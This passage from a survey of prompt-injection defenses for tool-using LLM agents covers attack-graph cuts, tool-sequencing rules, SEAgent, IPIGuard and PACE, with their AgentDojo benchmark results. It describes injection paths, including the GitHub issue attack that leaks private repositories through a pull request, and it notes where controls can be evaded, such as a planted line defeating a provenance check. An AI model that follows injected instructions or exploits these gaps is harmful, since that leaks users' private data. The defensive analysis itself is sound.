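No single step is on all four paths, since paths 1 and 4 share no steps. Removing both steps in any of six pairs would block all four. One pair is reading issues and reading web pages, another is reading the repository and reading the database, and a third is sending email and opening pull requests. If the agent fixes bugs, its owner might remove email and restrict the database, but path 1 would remain. To close it, the owner would also have to give up something the agent needs.

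This is the problem that Sheyner and colleagues proved NP-complete. With their fast alternative, which removes one kind of step at a time, an owner might start with the repository, which is on three paths, and then remove any step of path 4. (When the owner can cut every edge separately and no step has joint conditions, the cheapest set is easy to compute, by a standard method called minimum cut. The difficulty arises because one change, such as removing the email tool, affects many edges, or because a step needs several things at once.)

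The smallest set of cuts is also not always the one that loses the least usefulness. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) aims to block every dangerous chain while losing as little usefulness as possible. It also describes a problem specific to agents, which is that there may be infinitely many such chains, so nobody can list them all in advance. It therefore assigns a fixed cut to each kind of file or memory. For configuration files that the agent obeys, it cuts the chain at any attempt to write to them. Ordinary files stay writable, but a powerful agent may not read one that contains untrusted text. An agent that must read an outside source loses its high-risk tools afterward.

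Some cuts also can't be enforced in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes an attack with three families of routes that share six necessary conditions. Removing any one condition would stop the attack, for example by adding an authorization check outside the agents that every destructive action must pass. An owner who can't guarantee such a check has to block all the routes, because blocking only one leaves the others open.

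In an identity attack graph, a choke point is a node that many attack paths pass through. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which describes an AI agent for authorized attacks on computer networks, analyzed a 48-node graph from a Microsoft Active Directory network. It ranked the nodes by betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest routes between other nodes run through a given node. The two highest-ranked nodes were steps that exploit administrator-level access. Tightening the certificate service behind one of them would cut more attack paths than repairing any single entry point. The easiest repair, turning off an outdated protocol at the start of one path, would leave parallel paths open.

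Closing a choke point is a good place to start, but it may leave some paths open. In the table of four paths, reading the repository is a choke point, but path 4 avoids it. Betweenness also counts routes that don't lead to anything valuable. In a single agent, the most obvious choke point is the model, because every path runs through it. Making the model more resistant makes every path less likely to succeed but isn't certain to close any of them, so the published controls mostly act on the tool calls instead.

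### Rules on which tool may follow which

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a rule for every ordered pair of tools:

ρ : T × T → {allow, deny, audit},

where T is the set of tools and ρ(tᵢ, tⱼ) states whether the agent may call tⱼ after tᵢ in the same run. To stop the GitHub attack, an owner could forbid opening a pull request after reading a private repository. The rule would also stop an agent that had a good reason to do both, because a rule about pairs ignores whether an untrusted issue came first. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented the framework, so there are no measurements of what it would block.

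In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enforced more detailed rules on agents as they run. One rule requires a shop's customer service agent to look up the customer's identity before opening an order, and to open only that customer's orders. Their system, Agent-C, checks each proposed call against the record of earlier calls. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call.

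| Model | Compliance with the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The perfect compliance follows from the design, because Agent-C doesn't let a forbidden call through. The gain in completed tasks is more surprising, but preventing violations can raise this measure because it counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule. The tests used shop and airline tasks with clear written policies, which suit such rules well. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar system that derives its rules from a manual and, when it blocks a call, tells the agent which call must come first.

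General rules did much worse on recorded attacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five rules that an owner could reuse for any agent, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". It tests them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the runs with no attack. For banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

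Much of this happens because the recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires one flags every risky call. Kekatos and colleagues found that rules separated attacks from ordinary work better when they used more of the history, such as where a payee's details came from. But an attacker can also write to that history. A single planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without raising more false alarms.

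### SEAgent's live graph of calls

In mandatory access control, a system enforces fixed rules that the programs under its control can't change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this to agents with a system called SEAgent. During each task it builds a graph of users, agents, tools and document collections, and adds an edge whenever information passes between two of them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of forbidden patterns. In simplified form, its main rule against injection is:

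```
deny  tool A -> ... -> tool B
if    A returns unverified outside content
and   B writes or executes
and   B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

The rule refers to labels instead of specific tools, so it also covers tools the owner adds later, as long as someone labels them. With suitable labels, it would have stopped the GitHub attack at the pull request. It would also have stopped an agent whose user had asked it to fix the bug described in an issue and propose the change.

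SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. It also blocked every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark, including a version with poisoned document collections. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a separate benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent wrongly flagged only two tasks. The share of correct tool calls rose slightly for tasks with one tool and with three or more, but fell from 79.3% to 71.3% for tasks with two. With SEAgent's memory component on, the average share of correct calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and the share for two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

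Measuring security and usefulness on separate tasks probably makes the trade-off between them look better than it is. Many realistic tasks require an agent to read outside content and then act on it. In Kekatos and colleagues' replay, five rules broadly similar to SEAgent's flagged most of AgentDojo's harmless banking runs. SEAgent's own false alarm rate on those runs would be more useful than separate security and usefulness scores.

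The labels are the other weak point. A language model proposes them, people correct them, and they don't change while the agent runs. Both false alarms arose because a tool for reading Wikipedia carried the label for unverified content. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling the tool as trusted in a real deployment. This would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the agent would then treat unverified content as trusted. SEAgent also allows any call that matches none of its rules, so a missing label can leave a path open without warning.

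### IPIGuard's planned graph

In *IPIGUARD*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the graph of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model plans every call using only the user's request, the tool descriptions and other trusted context. The plan is a tool dependency graph with no loops, in which an edge from one call to another means that the second needs the first one's result. The agent then follows the graph in order and fills in the missing arguments as results arrive.

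A fixed plan would fail whenever the agent found that it needed more information, so IPIGuard lets the agent add calls that only read data. An attack can still use a tool already in the plan, for instance when the user wants to pay a bill and the injected text is an instruction to pay someone else. IPIGuard then has the model treat the injected instruction as a separate call, returns a fake result without executing it, and prompts the model for the arguments of the planned call.

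These results are from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The attack figures are averages over four kinds of injection, except in the last two rows, which use only the strongest.

| Measure | No defense | IPIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Input tokens per task | 6,165 | 14,605 |
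| Time per task | 7.1 seconds | 13.9 seconds |

When there was no attack, the defended agent completed one fewer task out of 97. The main drawback is the extra tokens and time the defense uses. Planning provided most of the protection. The strongest attack succeeded 27.2% of the time with no defense, 3.2% with the fixed plan alone, and 0.6% with the two additions. Allowing extra reads mattered more for usefulness, since the agent completed only about half of its tasks without them.

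An and colleagues deliberately don't support requests such as "read my to-do list and pay the bills on it", because these authorize the agent to act on outside text. Such requests are among the main reasons for using an agent, so an owner whose users make many of them would lose far more than 1%. The assumption that reading is harmless also doesn't always hold. A tool that only reads may still be a sink, because a request for a web page goes to an outside server and can carry private data with it. In the GitHub case, IPIGuard might have let the agent read the private repositories but would probably have blocked the unplanned pull request.

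### Whether enforcement makes the list unnecessary

A monitor that checks every call against limits on where information may flow should stop a leak whichever path the attacker takes, so one could argue that listing paths in advance is wasted effort. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some theoretical support. It considers a mail tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. The tool's written instructions could tell the model to use a fixed template or to copy in a password, with the same code in both cases. The paper proves that if a review before deployment gives both versions the same verdict, it can't safely remove the limit from either.

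Their own system, PACE, decides on each tool call immediately before it runs, when the arguments and their origins are known. It looks for a cut, the lowest-weight set of edges whose removal would separate untrusted or protected data from the unsafe effect. Past calls can't be undone, so it can cut only the edges of the proposed call, usually by blocking it. A separate check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes. On eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and its usefulness fell by at most three percentage points. Most of the security came from the authorization check. The formal guarantee for the cut doesn't cover the tested version, which could restore calls that the cut had blocked.

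Owners still have to decide where to place such limits and what they are willing to lose, and a list of paths can help with both. The limits need labels for sources, private data and sinks, much the same as those used in toxic flow analysis. The limits work only where the monitor can intervene. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that the same request can have different outcomes depending on where it is checked. A monitor that covers only MCP calls would miss tools built into the agent, just as Snyk's scanner missed Cursor's built-in tools.

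The objection is stronger against exhaustive lists of paths. An owner who puts a limit in front of every sink gains little from a thousand variations of the same leak. A reachability check that includes the limits would show whether a route around them remains, and a few example paths would show which ordinary tasks the limits interrupt. Listing more paths helps mainly when a limit is too burdensome to apply everywhere.

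Graphs can also help after a compromise. *Airlock* (2026) computes a minimum-cost cut around affected agents while the others keep working. Its graph contains current activity and one further step that each agent's permissions allow, so it doesn't grow with the length of the log.

### When to rebuild the graph

Adding a tool, server, permission or credential can complete a path whose other steps already exist, and so can removing an approval step. The owner must update the closure after any of these changes. Removing a permission can't open a path in a monotonic graph, but it may close one that the owner still has controls in place to block.

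Tools can also change after approval. Acharya and Gupta propose storing a hash of each tool's definition, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and comparing it before every call. If the hashes don't match, the old label may be wrong. The check can't detect a server that changes its behavior but keeps the same description, so an owner who depends on someone else's server needs to repeat the direct tests from time to time. PACE starts a new version of its policy whenever someone changes a tool's declared inputs, the rules about its effects, the permissions or the connecting code. It is also reasonable to rebuild an attack graph after any of these changes.

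When the model changes, the owner can keep an over-approximate graph but has to retest the agent. A larger model can be more vulnerable. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.4% against one with 9 billion. Controls also need retesting. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed 22 sets of AgentDojo recordings, the same five rules caught between 48.4% and 91.7% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.
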